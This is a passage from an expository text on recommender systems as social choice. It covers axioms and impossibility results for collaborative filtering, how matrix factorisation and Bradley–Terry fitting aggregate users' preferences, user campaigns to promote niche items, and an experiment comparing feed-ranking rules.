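- *Translation invariance*: the predicted order stays the same if the ratings change to R′ᵢⱼ = αRᵢⱼ + βᵢ, with one positive α for everybody.

Scale invariance is attractive when ratings come from different sources, such as one film critic who marks out of 100 and another who gives up to four stars. It rules out all comparisons between users' ratings. Translation invariance is weaker and lets the rule compare how strongly different users prefer j to k.

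Pennock and colleagues checked these conditions against existing systems, including two algorithms that use only each person's ranking of titles. Yoav Freund and colleagues published one in 1998, and William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer published the other in 1999.

| Condition | Met by | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | All of them | |
| Unanimity | Ringo with squared differences, vector similarity | GroupLens |
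| Independence | GroupLens, Ringo, vector similarity | Cohen, Schapire and Singer |
| Scale invariance | Freund and colleagues; Cohen, Schapire and Singer | GroupLens, Ringo, vector similarity |
| Translation invariance | All of them | |

GroupLens can fail unanimity because it allows negative weights. Suppose Jana gives film 5 a rating of 5 and film 6 a rating of 4, while Karl gives them 5 and 2. Both prefer film 5, but if the averages and correlations stay as before, GroupLens predicts that Ivo will give film 5 a rating of 3 and film 6 a rating of 4. Karl's weight is negative, so his strong preference for film 5 counts against it and outweighs Jana's mild preference.

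The algorithm by Cohen, Schapire and Singer has two stages. The first satisfies unanimity, independence and scale invariance, but its output can contain cycles, as majority voting's can. The second finds a ranking close to that output, in which the order of two titles may depend on a third.

The entries for vector similarity hold only if the weights stay fixed. Suppose the recipient has rated only title x. One neighbour rates x, j and k at 2, 2 and 1, and another rates them at 2, 1 and 2. The two neighbours have equal weights, so j and k tie. If the first neighbour then gives a 4 to title l, which the recipient has not seen, the cosine formula lowers that neighbour's weight from 0.67 to 0.4 and k moves ahead. Adding a constant to one neighbour's ratings also changes the weights, so translation invariance can fail too.

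### Copying one neighbour

The first proposition of Pennock and colleagues applies when there are at least three titles that the recipient has not rated. Universal domain, unanimity, independence and scale invariance then leave only one kind of rule, which copies a single neighbour. For some user i,

Rᵢⱼ > Rᵢₖ implies Pₐⱼ > Pₐₖ

for all titles j and k that the recipient has not rated.

The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. If we fix the ratings of the titles the recipient has rated, the rule still has to combine the neighbours' ratings of the remaining titles into one ranking. Scale invariance rules out comparing ratings between neighbours, so the version of Arrow's theorem for utilities applies and one neighbour must be a dictator. The fixed ratings can determine who that is, so the dictator may be the recipient's closest match. If this neighbour has not rated some of the remaining titles,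 a second neighbour decides the order of those, and so on.

A dictator of this kind is much less objectionable than a political one. Each recipient can have a different dictator, and following the critic whose taste is closest to yours is a reasonable way to choose films. But the rule ignores everyone else, even if a hundred other close matches all disagree with that critic.

Designers have nevertheless found it useful to give closer neighbours extra weight. Breese and colleagues raised correlations to the power of 2.5, so that a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 outweighed one with 0.3 by about 16 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. With a large enough exponent, the closest neighbour determines the prediction almost entirely. The exponent of 2.5 improved their ranking scores by 4.8% on average but had no significant effect on the accuracy of individual predicted ratings.

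### Averaging the neighbours

The second proposition replaces scale invariance with translation invariance. The rule must then use a weighted average. There are weights wᵢ, none negative and at least one positive, such that

Σᵢ wᵢRᵢⱼ > Σᵢ wᵢRᵢₖ implies Pₐⱼ > Pₐₖ

Copying one neighbour is still possible, since all the other weights can be zero.

Pennock and colleagues take their proof, which is mainly geometric, from Roberts. When the rule compares j with k, it can use only the list of differences Rᵢⱼ − Rᵢₖ, one for each neighbour. If one list puts j above k and another puts k above l, then j must rank above l, and the differences between j and l are the sum of the two lists. So the sum of two lists that favour the first title in a comparison also favours the first title. Multiplying a list by a positive number does not change which title it favours, and reversing all its signs reverses the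 result. A flat boundary therefore separates the lists that favour the first title from those that favour the second. The weights describe the slope of this boundary, and unanimity prevents any of them from being negative.

An example shows how the two propositions differ. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| | Weight | Title j | Title k |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
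| Second neighbour | 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Third neighbour | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Weighted average if the first neighbour's ratings are ten times higher | | 26 | 30.8 |

The weighted average ranks j above k at first, but it ranks k above j once we multiply the first neighbour's ratings by ten. Adding ten to those ratings instead would raise both averages by 6 and leave j ahead. A rule that copies the first neighbour ranks k above j in all three cases.

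A designer can restore scale invariance by converting each user's ratings to a scale from 0, for that user's lowest rating, to 1, for the highest. But the first proposition implies that the rule must then violate another condition, unless it copies one neighbour. This rule violates independence, because a neighbour's rating of a third title can change the order of j and k. Suppose the neighbours have rated only j and k. The first neighbour's converted ratings are 0 for j and 1 for k, the others' are 1 and 0, and k wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose the first neighbour has also given a 1 to title l, which the recipient has not seen. That neighbour's 4 for j then converts to 0.75 instead of 0, and j wins by 0.85 to 0.6.

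### Negative weights

Neither proposition allows the negative weights that GroupLens uses. The third does, and it relies on Harsanyi's theorem. It assumes that ratings are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and it replaces unanimity with a condition about ties: if every other user gives j and k the same rating, the two predictions must be equal. Pennock and colleagues conclude that

Pₐⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢⱼ

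where the weights can be any real numbers. As in Harsanyi's theorem, they may be negative.

The argument needs a stronger condition than the one stated, which covers only pairs of titles. If no two titles receive identical ratings from everyone, that condition doesn't limit the predictions. Harsanyi's premise is stronger because it also covers lotteries.

Star ratings may not be utilities in this sense either. If they were, someone who rated three films 5, 3 and 1 would be indifferent between watching the film rated 3 for certain and tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two.

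### Is prediction a kind of social choice?

One can object that a voting rule chooses something for all the voters, so each is entitled to a fair say, whereas a filter estimates what one person likes. Karl has no reason to complain if his low rating raises the rating predicted for Ivo, because Karl does not have to watch the film. On this view, neighbours' ratings are evidence, and a filter should be judged only by its accuracy.

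Researchers have often judged filters by how accurately they predict ratings. Resnick and colleagues wrote that the main test of any scoring method would be how well it predicted ratings deleted from the table. Breese and colleagues defined the prediction, from a statistical point of view, as the recipient's expected rating given the recipient's past ratings. This definition includes no notion of fairness between neighbours.

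Pennock and colleagues reply that researchers do not agree on how to measure accuracy, and that tests cover a limited number of cases while theorems cover all of them. One test on the film data gives the first point some support. Vector similarity ranked titles almost as well as correlation, scoring 22 to correlation's 23, but its predicted ratings were off by an average of 2.1 points on a 0-to-5 scale, compared with 1.0 for correlation. This result is a good reason to choose a test that matches how people will use the system, but it does not show that a filter should satisfy unanimity or independence.

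The second point is weaker. Boutilier and colleagues note that Arrow's theorem shows only that every rule except dictatorship gives an unreasonable result for some set of preferences, not that aggregation fails in general. The same is true of collaborative filtering, so a designer may never encounter the rating tables on which a filter goes wrong.

Collaborative filters have social effects whatever their purpose. Stray and colleagues observe that any collaborative recommender combines users' preferences in some mechanical way, and the result affects which creators find an audience. Resnick and colleagues anticipated that errors in early ratings would not all be corrected. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, later readers will open it and correct the score, but if they rate it too low, people who would have liked it may never open it. A test that uses only the ratings people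 chose to give may not detect this, because the ratings that would reveal the mistake are missing.

Accuracy can also differ between recipients. *Tailored Recommendations* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2020) mentions the difficulty of serving "gray sheep", users whose ratings do not correlate strongly with anyone else's. A filter can be accurate on average and still serve these users badly.

The objection is therefore right about neighbours, who have no claim to equal weight in a prediction of someone else's taste. In the welfare framework, a filter only helps estimate the utility functions. Fairness matters for the people who receive the recommendations and the creators who depend on them. The conditions of Pennock, Horvitz and Giles can still be useful, but a designer who adopts one should be able to explain how it improves predictions.

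### Which conditions should a predictor drop?

A predictor does not need to satisfy the other conditions on every possible table of ratings. Filtering works only because people's tastes are related, so tables in which they are unrelated do not matter much. Unanimity, as Pennock, Horvitz and Giles define it, applies only if every other user has rated both titles. This hardly ever happens on a large site where people rate 3% of the catalogue, so the condition mostly restricts how the filter behaves on tables that will never occur.

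Independence is the next condition to drop. In the example, the first neighbour's rating of 1 for title l showed that the difference between their 4 and their 5 was a small part of the range they use. That rating was therefore relevant to the choice between j and k, even though the recipient had not seen l. Pennock and colleagues defend independence because it keeps a ranking stable when a new title is added. Stability is convenient, but a predictor should change its ranking if the new title provides useful information. Matrix factorisation, which learns patterns from the whole table at once, does not satisfy independence either.

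Some evidence supports keeping scale invariance, which corrects for how individuals use the rating scale. In *Scale And Translation Invariant Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Lemire (2005) modified a range of filters to make them scale and translation invariant, which generally improved their accuracy on film and joke ratings. Among the simplest and fastest methods, the invariant ones did at least 3% better than the others, a modest gain.

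Whether to keep unanimity depends on how much data there is. Resnick and colleagues give a good argument for negative weights. If a reader misunderstands the scale and gives the best articles a 1, a negative weight turns that 1 into a prediction of 5 for someone with the same tastes. But strong negative correlations often arise by chance when two people have rated few of the same titles. If ratings were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about 29% of pairs with three titles in common would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. Ivo's correlations with Jana and Karl rest on three films, so a cautious designer would set the negative weight to zero until there were more ratings.

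### Matching the recipient's own ratings

Danan and colleagues start from two different principles. A recommendation must never contradict a preference the recipient has expressed, and it must follow any preference that all the other users share. They prove that, if users' preferences obey expected utility theory, such recommendations must come from *virtual guides*. A virtual guide is a weighted sum of the other users' utilities, with nonnegative weights and possibly an added constant, that exactly reproduces the recipient's own ratings.

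In their example, one recipient has rated three of five films and two other users have rated all of them:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 3 | 4 | 6 | ? | ? |
| First user | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Second user | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Correlation filter | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Virtual guide | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |

The recipient's ratings have a correlation of 0.76 with the first user's and 0 with the second's, so the filter gives no weight to the second user and recommends film 5. But the average of the two users' ratings matches the recipient's three ratings exactly, and using that average would lead to recommending film 4. Ratings that are uncorrelated with the recipient's can therefore still help explain them when combined with another user's ratings.

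Danan and colleagues also use the example to argue that collaborative filtering violates unanimity, since both users prefer film 3 to film 5 while the filter ranks film 5 higher. The example does not violate the condition that Pennock, Horvitz and Giles use, because the recipient has already rated film 3. The problem comes from comparing an actual rating with a predicted one. If the filter had predicted a rating for film 3 from the same averages and weights, it would have predicted 8.3, well above its rating for film 5.

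Exact matching is a demanding requirement when people rate carelessly, because a single mistaken star can change the weights or leave no guide at all. With few ratings, there may be many guides that disagree. A cautious system would then recommend one title over another only if all the guides agree. Danan and colleagues prove that, among rules satisfying both principles, only this one never reverses an earlier recommendation when the recipient adds ratings, as long as at least one guide remains. However, this rule often leaves titles unranked. They also prove that, with three or more titles, any rule that satisfies both principles and always gives a complete ranking must sometimes reverse its recommendations when other users add ratings.

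This approach has an advantage over a weighted average: duplicating a fake account does not change the set of guides, whereas every copy adds weight to an average. A single fake account can still affect the result. The method also needs testing on real ratings, since the example does not show whether the recipient would prefer film 4.

### Letting the recipient choose whom to trust

A system can also ask recipients whose opinions should count. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, study a network in which people name others they trust. Some people have voted for or against an item, and the system gives everyone else a positive, negative or neutral recommendation. They consider five axioms:

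- *Symmetry*: names do not matter, and the system treats positive and negative votes alike.
- *Positive response*: if a recipient with a neutral recommendation adds a link to a new supporter of the item, the recommendation becomes positive.
- *Independence of irrelevant stuff*: people whom the recipient cannot reach through links of trust do not matter, and neither do the links of people who have voted, since they have made up their own minds.
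- *Neighbourhood consensus*: if all the people whom a non-voter trusts support the item, and they have no other links, the system can count the non-voter as a supporter too.
- *Transitivity*: if the recipient trusts group A more than group B, and B more than group C, then the recipient trusts A more than C. Trusting A more than B means getting a positive recommendation when A votes for an item and B votes against it.

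No system satisfies all five, but for any four, some system satisfies them. In an example like the one in the proof, Sonia trusts four people in group A, three in group B and two in group C. Each of the three people in B trusts one further member of C, whom nobody else trusts.

| Votes for | Votes against | Count for Sonia | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 to 3 | Positive |
| B | C | 3 to 2 | Positive |
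| A | C | 4 to 5 | Negative |

In the second row, the members of B have voted, so their links to C do not matter. In the third row, they have not voted, and each adopts the negative view of the person they trust in C. Sonia therefore trusts A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

This cycle is less troubling than the one in majority voting because each row concerns a different item with different voters, and the system never has to rank the three groups. Andersen and colleagues replace transitivity with two axioms about how trust passes along links, and prove that only one system satisfies the revised set of axioms. That system uses a random walk that starts at the recipient, follows trust links and stops at the first person who has voted. The recommendation is positive if the walk is more likely to end at a supporter than at an opponent. In the third row, the chances are 4/9 and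 5/9, so the recommendation is negative.

The random walk also removes an incentive to lie. People who want others to see a positive recommendation cannot do better than vote for the item, even if they create fake accounts. They have no control over the walk before it reaches them or one of their fake accounts, and once it does, they want it to stop there with a positive vote. A similarity-based filter offers less protection, because a fake user can gain weight by copying the target's ratings. But people may trust friends whose tastes are quite different from their own, and trust links do not reveal this.

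Lev and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Group Recommendations*, extend the model to friends who need a single recommendation, such as a restaurant for the evening. Here the system chooses for a group, so fairness between its members matters directly. They want members' opinions to count for more than outsiders', but outsiders to have some influence on undecided members. They also want the whole group to get a recommendation if it can be divided into smaller groups that all get that recommendation and no other division supports the opposite one. They prove that no system can meet these requirements together with symmetry, positive response and independence. With three different requirements about how influence spreads, a version of the random walk is again the only solution.

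## How trained recommenders weigh one user against another

Engineers who build a recommender choose a model and a *loss function*, the formula whose value training minimizes, and these choices determine how much each user's tastes count. Few companies use axioms to choose an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, and its examples include ranking models trained on clicks.

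### Matrix factorisation

*Matrix factorisation*, a common form of collaborative filtering, describes every user and every item by a short list of k numbers. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the user's numbers by the matching numbers for the item and adds up the products. If xᵤ is user u's list, yᵢ is item i's list and rᵤᵢ is a known rating, training looks for the lists that minimise

Σ (rᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)²

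where the sum runs over all known ratings. There is usually also a penalty on large numbers. Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2018), in *Equality of Voice*, used a version of this method to predict how readers of a Norwegian news site would rate stories they had not opened. Because k is much smaller than the number of items, the model cannot store everyone's tastes separately. It has to describe people as mixtures of k patterns that many of them share.

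Suppose seven users have rated two items. Five give item 1 a rating of 1 and item 2 a rating of 0, and the other two do the reverse. With k = 2, the model can reproduce the table exactly, but with k = 1 it can represent only one pattern. The size of a pattern is its *singular value*. For a group of users who share a single taste and like nothing that anyone else likes, this is the square root of the sum of their squared ratings. The singular value is √5 (about 2.24) for the group of five and √2 (about 1.41) for the group of two.

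A model that can learn only one pattern has the lowest squared error when it learns the taste of the five users. It predicts their ratings correctly and predicts 0 for both items for the other two users, which gives a total squared error of 2. Learning the two users' taste instead would give an error of 5. If the system breaks ties by popularity, it shows item 1 to everyone, including the two users who don't want it.

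With separate groups like these, the model keeps the k groups with the largest sums of squared ratings and drops the rest. This is harsher on the dropped groups than maximizing total utility, which would mean showing all seven users their favourites, for a total of 7 instead of 5.

Giving the minority's errors more weight does not solve the problem. If the two users' errors count three times, their pattern has a squared size of 6 instead of 2, so the model keeps it and drops the taste of the five. Adding a second pattern would serve everyone, and so would subtracting each user's average rating before training. The five users' ratings would then become 0.5 and −0.5, and the other two users' would become −0.5 and 0.5, so a single pattern could represent both groups as opposites. But subtracting averages reduces the number of patterns needed by only one, however many groups there are, and it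 does not work with the version that Chakraborty and colleagues used, which allows no negative numbers.

### When minority tastes disappear

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* proves a general version of this result. Its model has three tables, which hold what users really like, the ratings they give, and a simplified version of those ratings that the system learns. The system learns patterns in the ratings in order of singular value, largest first, and stops when the next singular value is no larger than a cut-off α. A high α represents a platform with little time or computing power for learning about its users. The system then shows each user the item with the highest learned rating, and social welfare is the sum of users' real ratings of the items they see.

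Minority tastes vanish under these conditions:

- The users form two groups that like entirely different items.
- Every pattern in the majority's ratings has a larger singular value than any pattern in the minority's.
- The cut-off α lies between the two sets of singular values.
- Everyone rates honestly.

Every majority user then gets a favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that is worth nothing to them. In the seven-user example, this happens when α is between 1.41 and 2.24.

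"Majority" here is defined by singular values, not by the number of people, so a small group that gives high ratings can be the majority. The second condition is hard to meet because a large group usually contains small subgroups with unusual tastes. An appendix proves a similar result for groups whose tastes overlap.

Missing data can have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, ten users could rate ten items, and two of the users each like one item that nobody else likes. Suppose those two ratings out of the hundred are missing. The system selects a table of ratings with the fewest patterns that fits the remaining ratings. The simplest such table gives both niche items a zero from everyone, so the two users who like them get poor recommendations. Other tables with equally few patterns may also fit the data, so this failure is likely but not certain.

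### Rating on behalf of others

Some users try to correct this themselves. On TikTok, readers who believed the algorithm was suppressing books by marginalised authors deliberately engaged with videos about those books. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models such a campaign by letting some majority users, the helpers, rate a niche item η instead of an honest 0.

In the example with seven users, suppose the cut-off α is 1.5 and each helper gives item 2 a rating of 0.9. The result depends on how many of the five users help:

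| Helpers | Second singular value | What the system shows | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | Item 1 to everyone | 5 |
| 1 | 1.58 | Each user's favourite | 7 |
| 2 | 1.54 | Each user's favourite | 7 |
| 3 | 1.41 | Item 1 to everyone | 5 |
| 4 | 1.23 | Item 2 to everyone | 2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | Item 2 to everyone | 2 |

One or two helpers make the second pattern large enough for the system to keep. With three, so many fans of item 1 also seem to like item 2 that the two tastes look like one. With four or five, item 2 has stronger ratings than item 1 within this merged taste, so the system shows it even to people who only pretended to like it.

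The paper gives conditions that guarantee success. The people who want the niche item must like nothing else, and η must be lower than every majority user's top rating, so that the helpers still get their own favourites. The cut-off must exceed all of the minority's singular values and also satisfy

α² < min(s², q + hη²) − ηt√m

where h is the number of helpers, q is the sum of the squared ratings that the niche item's real fans give it, s is the smallest singular value among the majority's patterns, m is the number of popular items, and t is the highest total rating that the helpers give to any one popular item. The last term is large when the helpers share the same favourites. A campaign therefore has the best chance if its members' own tastes are varied. When the conditions hold, the fans of the niche item gain and nobody gets a worse recommendation.

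The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example they cannot hold, because all the helpers have the same favourite, yet one or two helpers still succeed. The paper also gives an algorithm that calculates a suitable η and tolerates small errors in its inputs. But those inputs include α and s, which users cannot see, so a real campaign would have to guess whether more support would help or backfire.

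According to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a successful campaign also benefits the platform, whether the platform values accurate recommendations or total engagement. Total engagement is a poor guide to welfare, though, because it rises with every insincere rating. In the example, total ratings rise from 7 to 7.9 with one helper and to 11.5 with five, even though welfare with five helpers has fallen to 2. The model also leaves out the time and effort helpers spend on items they do not enjoy.

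### A simulated campaign on Goodreads

The researchers then simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Their recommender was a small language model instead of a factorised table. For each user, it read up to 25 earlier interactions with young-adult books, followed by four books from 2015, and had to pick the two that the user had added to their shelf. After training on 85,238 users, it picked both books correctly for 66.9% of 21,310 other users. It picked at least one correctly for 98.8%, compared with the 83% expected from random guessing.

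The model did much worse with niche books. The researchers chose ten books by little-known authors and tested the model on readers who had shelved them, using books by popular authors as the wrong answers. The model recommended the niche book in 47 of 149 cases. The researchers then changed the training data to simulate a campaign by 80% of the users who had shelved one of the thirty most popular books. In one version, each participant shelved one of the ten niche books and interacted with an earlier book by just one of the ten authors. After retraining on that version, the model recommended the niche book in 145 of the 149 cases.

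The campaign made recommendations slightly worse overall. The share of users with two correct recommendations fell from 66.9% to 64.8%, a drop of about 460 people in the test group. The paper describes the loss as minimal because the share with at least one correct recommendation fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The total number of correct recommendations fell by about 1.4%. A designer who adds up correct recommendations would therefore reject the campaign, while one who gives priority to badly served readers might welcome it.

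The gain for niche readers is also less impressive than it looks, because everyone in that test had shelved one of the ten books. A model that had only learned to pick those books whenever they appeared would have done just as well. A turnout of 80% is very high, and the researchers expect smaller campaigns to work but did not test any.

Small-scale efforts to influence other people's feeds seem to be common. In a May 2025 survey of 100 people in the United States, 57 believed that their own interactions affected what others saw. Twenty had deliberately engaged with something to influence other people's feeds, 20 had deliberately avoided engaging for that reason, and 32 had done at least one of the two, in effect voting on what others see. Most of those who engaged wanted to promote particular creators or sources, while those who held back often mentioned harmful content or politics. The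 sample is too small to show how common this is among all users.

### One score learned from everyone's comparisons

A platform may also want to give each item a score that is the same for all users, such as how useful a comment is. It can show people pairs of comments, ask which one they prefer, and fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of each choice depends on the gap between the two comments' scores. This is a sensible way to estimate a shared opinion if people agree except for random mistakes, but if they disagree, it combines their conflicting preferences into one ranking, as an election does.

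In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. Here, an option's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison, which gives the same order as the usual points. At the best fit, no small change to an option's score can improve the predictions, so each option's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The formula that turns a score into a predicted win rate is the same for every option and always increases with the score, so an option with a higher actual win rate must also have a higher score.

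Suppose 60% of people rank three comments a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. The fit then gives these scores, with a set to 0:

| Comment | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted model ranks comment b first, although a majority prefers comment a to b and a is most people's favourite. The model predicts that 58% would choose b over a, when only 40% would.

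Choosing b may still be a good result, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Either way, an engineer who fits the model chooses a compromise over the majority's favourite, probably without meaning to.

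### How creators and voters can exploit it

In both rankings, c comes directly below b, as an inferior copy of b would. Without c, comment a wins by 60 to 40, so b's author can take first place by also posting a slightly worse version of b. If a's author responds in the same way, a regains the lead, with an average of 73% to b's 60%.

Halpern and colleagues worry about near-duplicates because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Feeds have a similar problem with reposts and copied videos. One remedy they describe, by Procaccia and colleagues, gives less weight to options that closely resemble others. The designer then has to decide what counts as close.

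Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can also affect the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to rank the comments a, c, b, the averages become 60% for a, 50% for c and 40% for b, so their favourite, a, wins.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers about topics other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training the chatbot on users' comparisons of answers teaches it to mention the grants less often, even though a minority of students badly need the information.

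Suppose, for example, that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of students and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. The average student gains 1.2, but an answer that mentions the grants loses the comparison by 80 to 20. A model fitted to utility ratings by least squares would estimate the average and so favour mentioning them. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons therefore changes the implied rule from a Borda count to a utilitarian sum, as long as the ratings are comparable between people.

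The two methods give the same ranking if people's disagreements are equally large and random for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are. But knowing which comparisons came from the same person can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to optimise any welfare function, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

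A routine step in preparing the data can change the rule. If engineers replace everyone's answers about each pair with the majority's answer, the fitted model ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, a beats both others, so it comes first.

### When the Borda result applies to recommenders

Both papers are about language models, but the proof does not require the options to be text. It also applies to a recommender that learns one score per item for all users, as long as each score can vary freely, there are plenty of comparisons, and both items in each pair come at random from the same pool. Real recommenders often do not meet these conditions.

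Many recommenders are personalised, so they do not have to combine the preferences of users whom their input data distinguishes. A sufficiently flexible model that is given users' countries but not their incomes would take a separate Borda count within each country. Students on low incomes could still be outvoted by other users in their country.

The recommender also decides which items appear together, so a feed does not pair them at random. In the example with three comments, suppose a and b are equally common in the pool. Then b comes first only if c makes up more than a fifth of the pool, so a platform that rarely shows c would rank a first. If some items are mostly paired with weak items and others with strong ones, the scores may not follow the Borda count at all.

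Many models calculate scores from features that items share, such as topic or length, instead of fitting a separate score for each item. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear model of this kind can rank one option above another that everybody prefers. The model must use one set of weights for all comparisons, and the weights that best fit most comparisons may get a unanimous one wrong.

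### Active users count for more

The loss function for matrix factorisation has one term for every known rating, so a user with 1,000 ratings contributes 100 times as many terms as a user with ten. Lists of popular items have the same bias towards active users. Chakraborty and colleagues compare a "most viewed" list to *weighted voting*, an election in which people can vote as often as they like.

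The researchers measured participation in Twitter's trending topics using a 1% sample of tweets posted in the United States in 2017. On average, only 0.052% of the 15 million users in the data used a hashtag in a given period of up to 15 minutes, and just 35% of those who did used only one hashtag once. Most trending topics had the support of less than 0.001% of users, or fewer than 150 people. The real shares must have been higher, because the sample included only one tweet in a hundred. On the Norwegian news site, where the researchers had fuller records, 4.5% of readers opened a story on a typical day.

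Chakraborty and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing ten hashtags. To include people who had not posted, they inferred each user's ranking of the hashtags from the accounts the user followed. They counted a user as satisfied if the list contained one of their ten highest-ranked hashtags, and as disliking a hashtag if it ranked in their bottom tenth.

| What counts as a vote | Satisfied users | Users who dislike the average chosen hashtag |
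|---|---|---|
| Every use of a hashtag | Under 50% | 25% |
| One vote per person who posted | Under 50% | About 5% |
| One inferred vote for every user | Over 70% | Almost none |

Limiting each person to one vote removed most of the disliked hashtags, but satisfaction rose above 50% only when silent users counted too. A more elaborate voting system based on the same inferred rankings gave similar results on both measures, so whose votes counted mattered more than how the researchers combined them.

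However, the comparison favours the last method, because the researchers judged every list by the same inferred rankings that this method used to choose its hashtags. They checked those rankings with only ten volunteers. Twitter kept its own method secret, but its actual trends overlapped most with the list that gave one vote to each person who posted, so it may not have given extra weight to people who posted repeatedly.

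### How much weight should active users get?

A platform that adds up engagement gives active users extra weight even when everyone has a personal feed. Suppose ten users watch 50 videos a day each and ninety users watch one each. The ten account for 500 of the 590 views, or 85%. If a new ranking raises their viewing by 10% and halves the viewing of the other ninety, total views rise to 595, so the new ranking scores higher.

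The platform could instead average the users' percentage changes, which would give a fall of 44%. Nash social welfare, which also depends on proportional changes, would reject the new ranking too. In training, engineers can divide each user's terms in the loss function by the number of ratings that user has given, but then one careless click from an occasional visitor has as much influence as a regular user's whole history.

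Activity can have an even larger effect in matrix factorisation, because singular values depend on the squares of the table's entries. Suppose a table records how often six people play two songs. If five of them play only song 1, once each, and the sixth plays only song 2, three times, the singular values are √5 and 3. A model with one pattern would keep the taste of the one heavy listener and drop that of the other five. Recording only whether someone has played a song would prevent this. As a compromise, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted each reader's viewing times in the news data, adjusted for the story, into five equal groups and converted these to ratings from 1 to 5. This put all readers on the same scale, but those who opened more stories still contributed more ratings.

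Giving every user equal weight may also be unfair. Someone who spends three hours a day on an app has more at stake than someone who opens it once a month, and a utilitarian would count all three hours if each were equally valuable to the user. But engagement totals don't show whether a heavy user benefits more, cannot stop scrolling, or is a bot.

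## Voting rules in place of a welfare total

Votes avoid most of the interpersonal comparisons that adding up utilities requires. If people either approve of a post or don't, and each approval counts once, nobody gains influence by reporting utilities on a longer scale. A voting rule is also easy to state and check. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues make this case in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), arguing that developers usually combine people's preferences implicitly, or not at all, and that social choice theory supplies criteria for judging how they do it. But votes do not show how much anyone cares, and the designer still has to pick a rule, which matters because different rules can turn the same votes into very different feeds.

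### Five feeds from the same votes

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared five such rules in an experiment, which also appeared in a 2026 version of the paper. First, 497 people in the United States upvoted, downvoted or skipped twelve posts about each of six topics. Three topics were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.

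The researchers then showed 995 other people three of the twelve posts on each topic. These participants stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Each was randomly assigned one of these rules for choosing posts:

- *Random* picks any three posts.
- *Total engagement* picks the posts with the most upvotes and downvotes combined.
- *Personalised engagement* shows liberals the posts that liberals upvoted most, and conservatives the posts that conservatives upvoted most.
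- *Bridging* picks the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- *Intelligence-based ranking* shows liberals the posts with the most conservative upvotes and liberal passes combined, and does the reverse for conservatives. It is meant to surface good arguments that a reader's own side neglects.

The researchers expected bridging to produce the most agreement on matters of opinion, and intelligence-based ranking to produce the most accurate predictions. To compare two rules, they repeatedly drew a group of 100 participants from each and measured the percentage of draws in which one rule's group improved more than the other's, with 50% meaning a tie.

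| Compared with | Bridging: agreement | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging beat personalised engagement but lost to the other three rules, including random choice. Intelligence-based ranking lost clearly to total engagement, whose posts participants found the least civil. Burton and colleagues call both hypotheses partially supported, but they had decided in advance that beating any one rival rule would count as partial support.

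The percentages are also less certain than they look. Each rule had only about 200 participants, so the groups of 100 overlapped heavily, and each column is based on three topics. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's 2026 summary of the study, reports that the effects varied by topic.

Bridging may have performed poorly partly because this version ranks posts only by how balanced their upvotes are between the two sides. A post with five upvotes from each side ranks above one with 90 from one side and 80 from the other, so the rule can favour posts that hardly anybody likes.

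The result for personalised engagement is more consistent. On average it did worse than every other rule on all three measures, yet its readers gave their posts the most upvotes and found them the most insightful. People most approved of the feeds that left them least accurate and most divided, which is awkward both for anyone who counts votes and for a designer who treats upvotes as utilities and adds them up.

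### Approval across a divide

Most versions of bridging-based ranking also require that people like the item. The simplest, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, scores each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Suppose a platform has 900 users in one political camp and 100 in the other:

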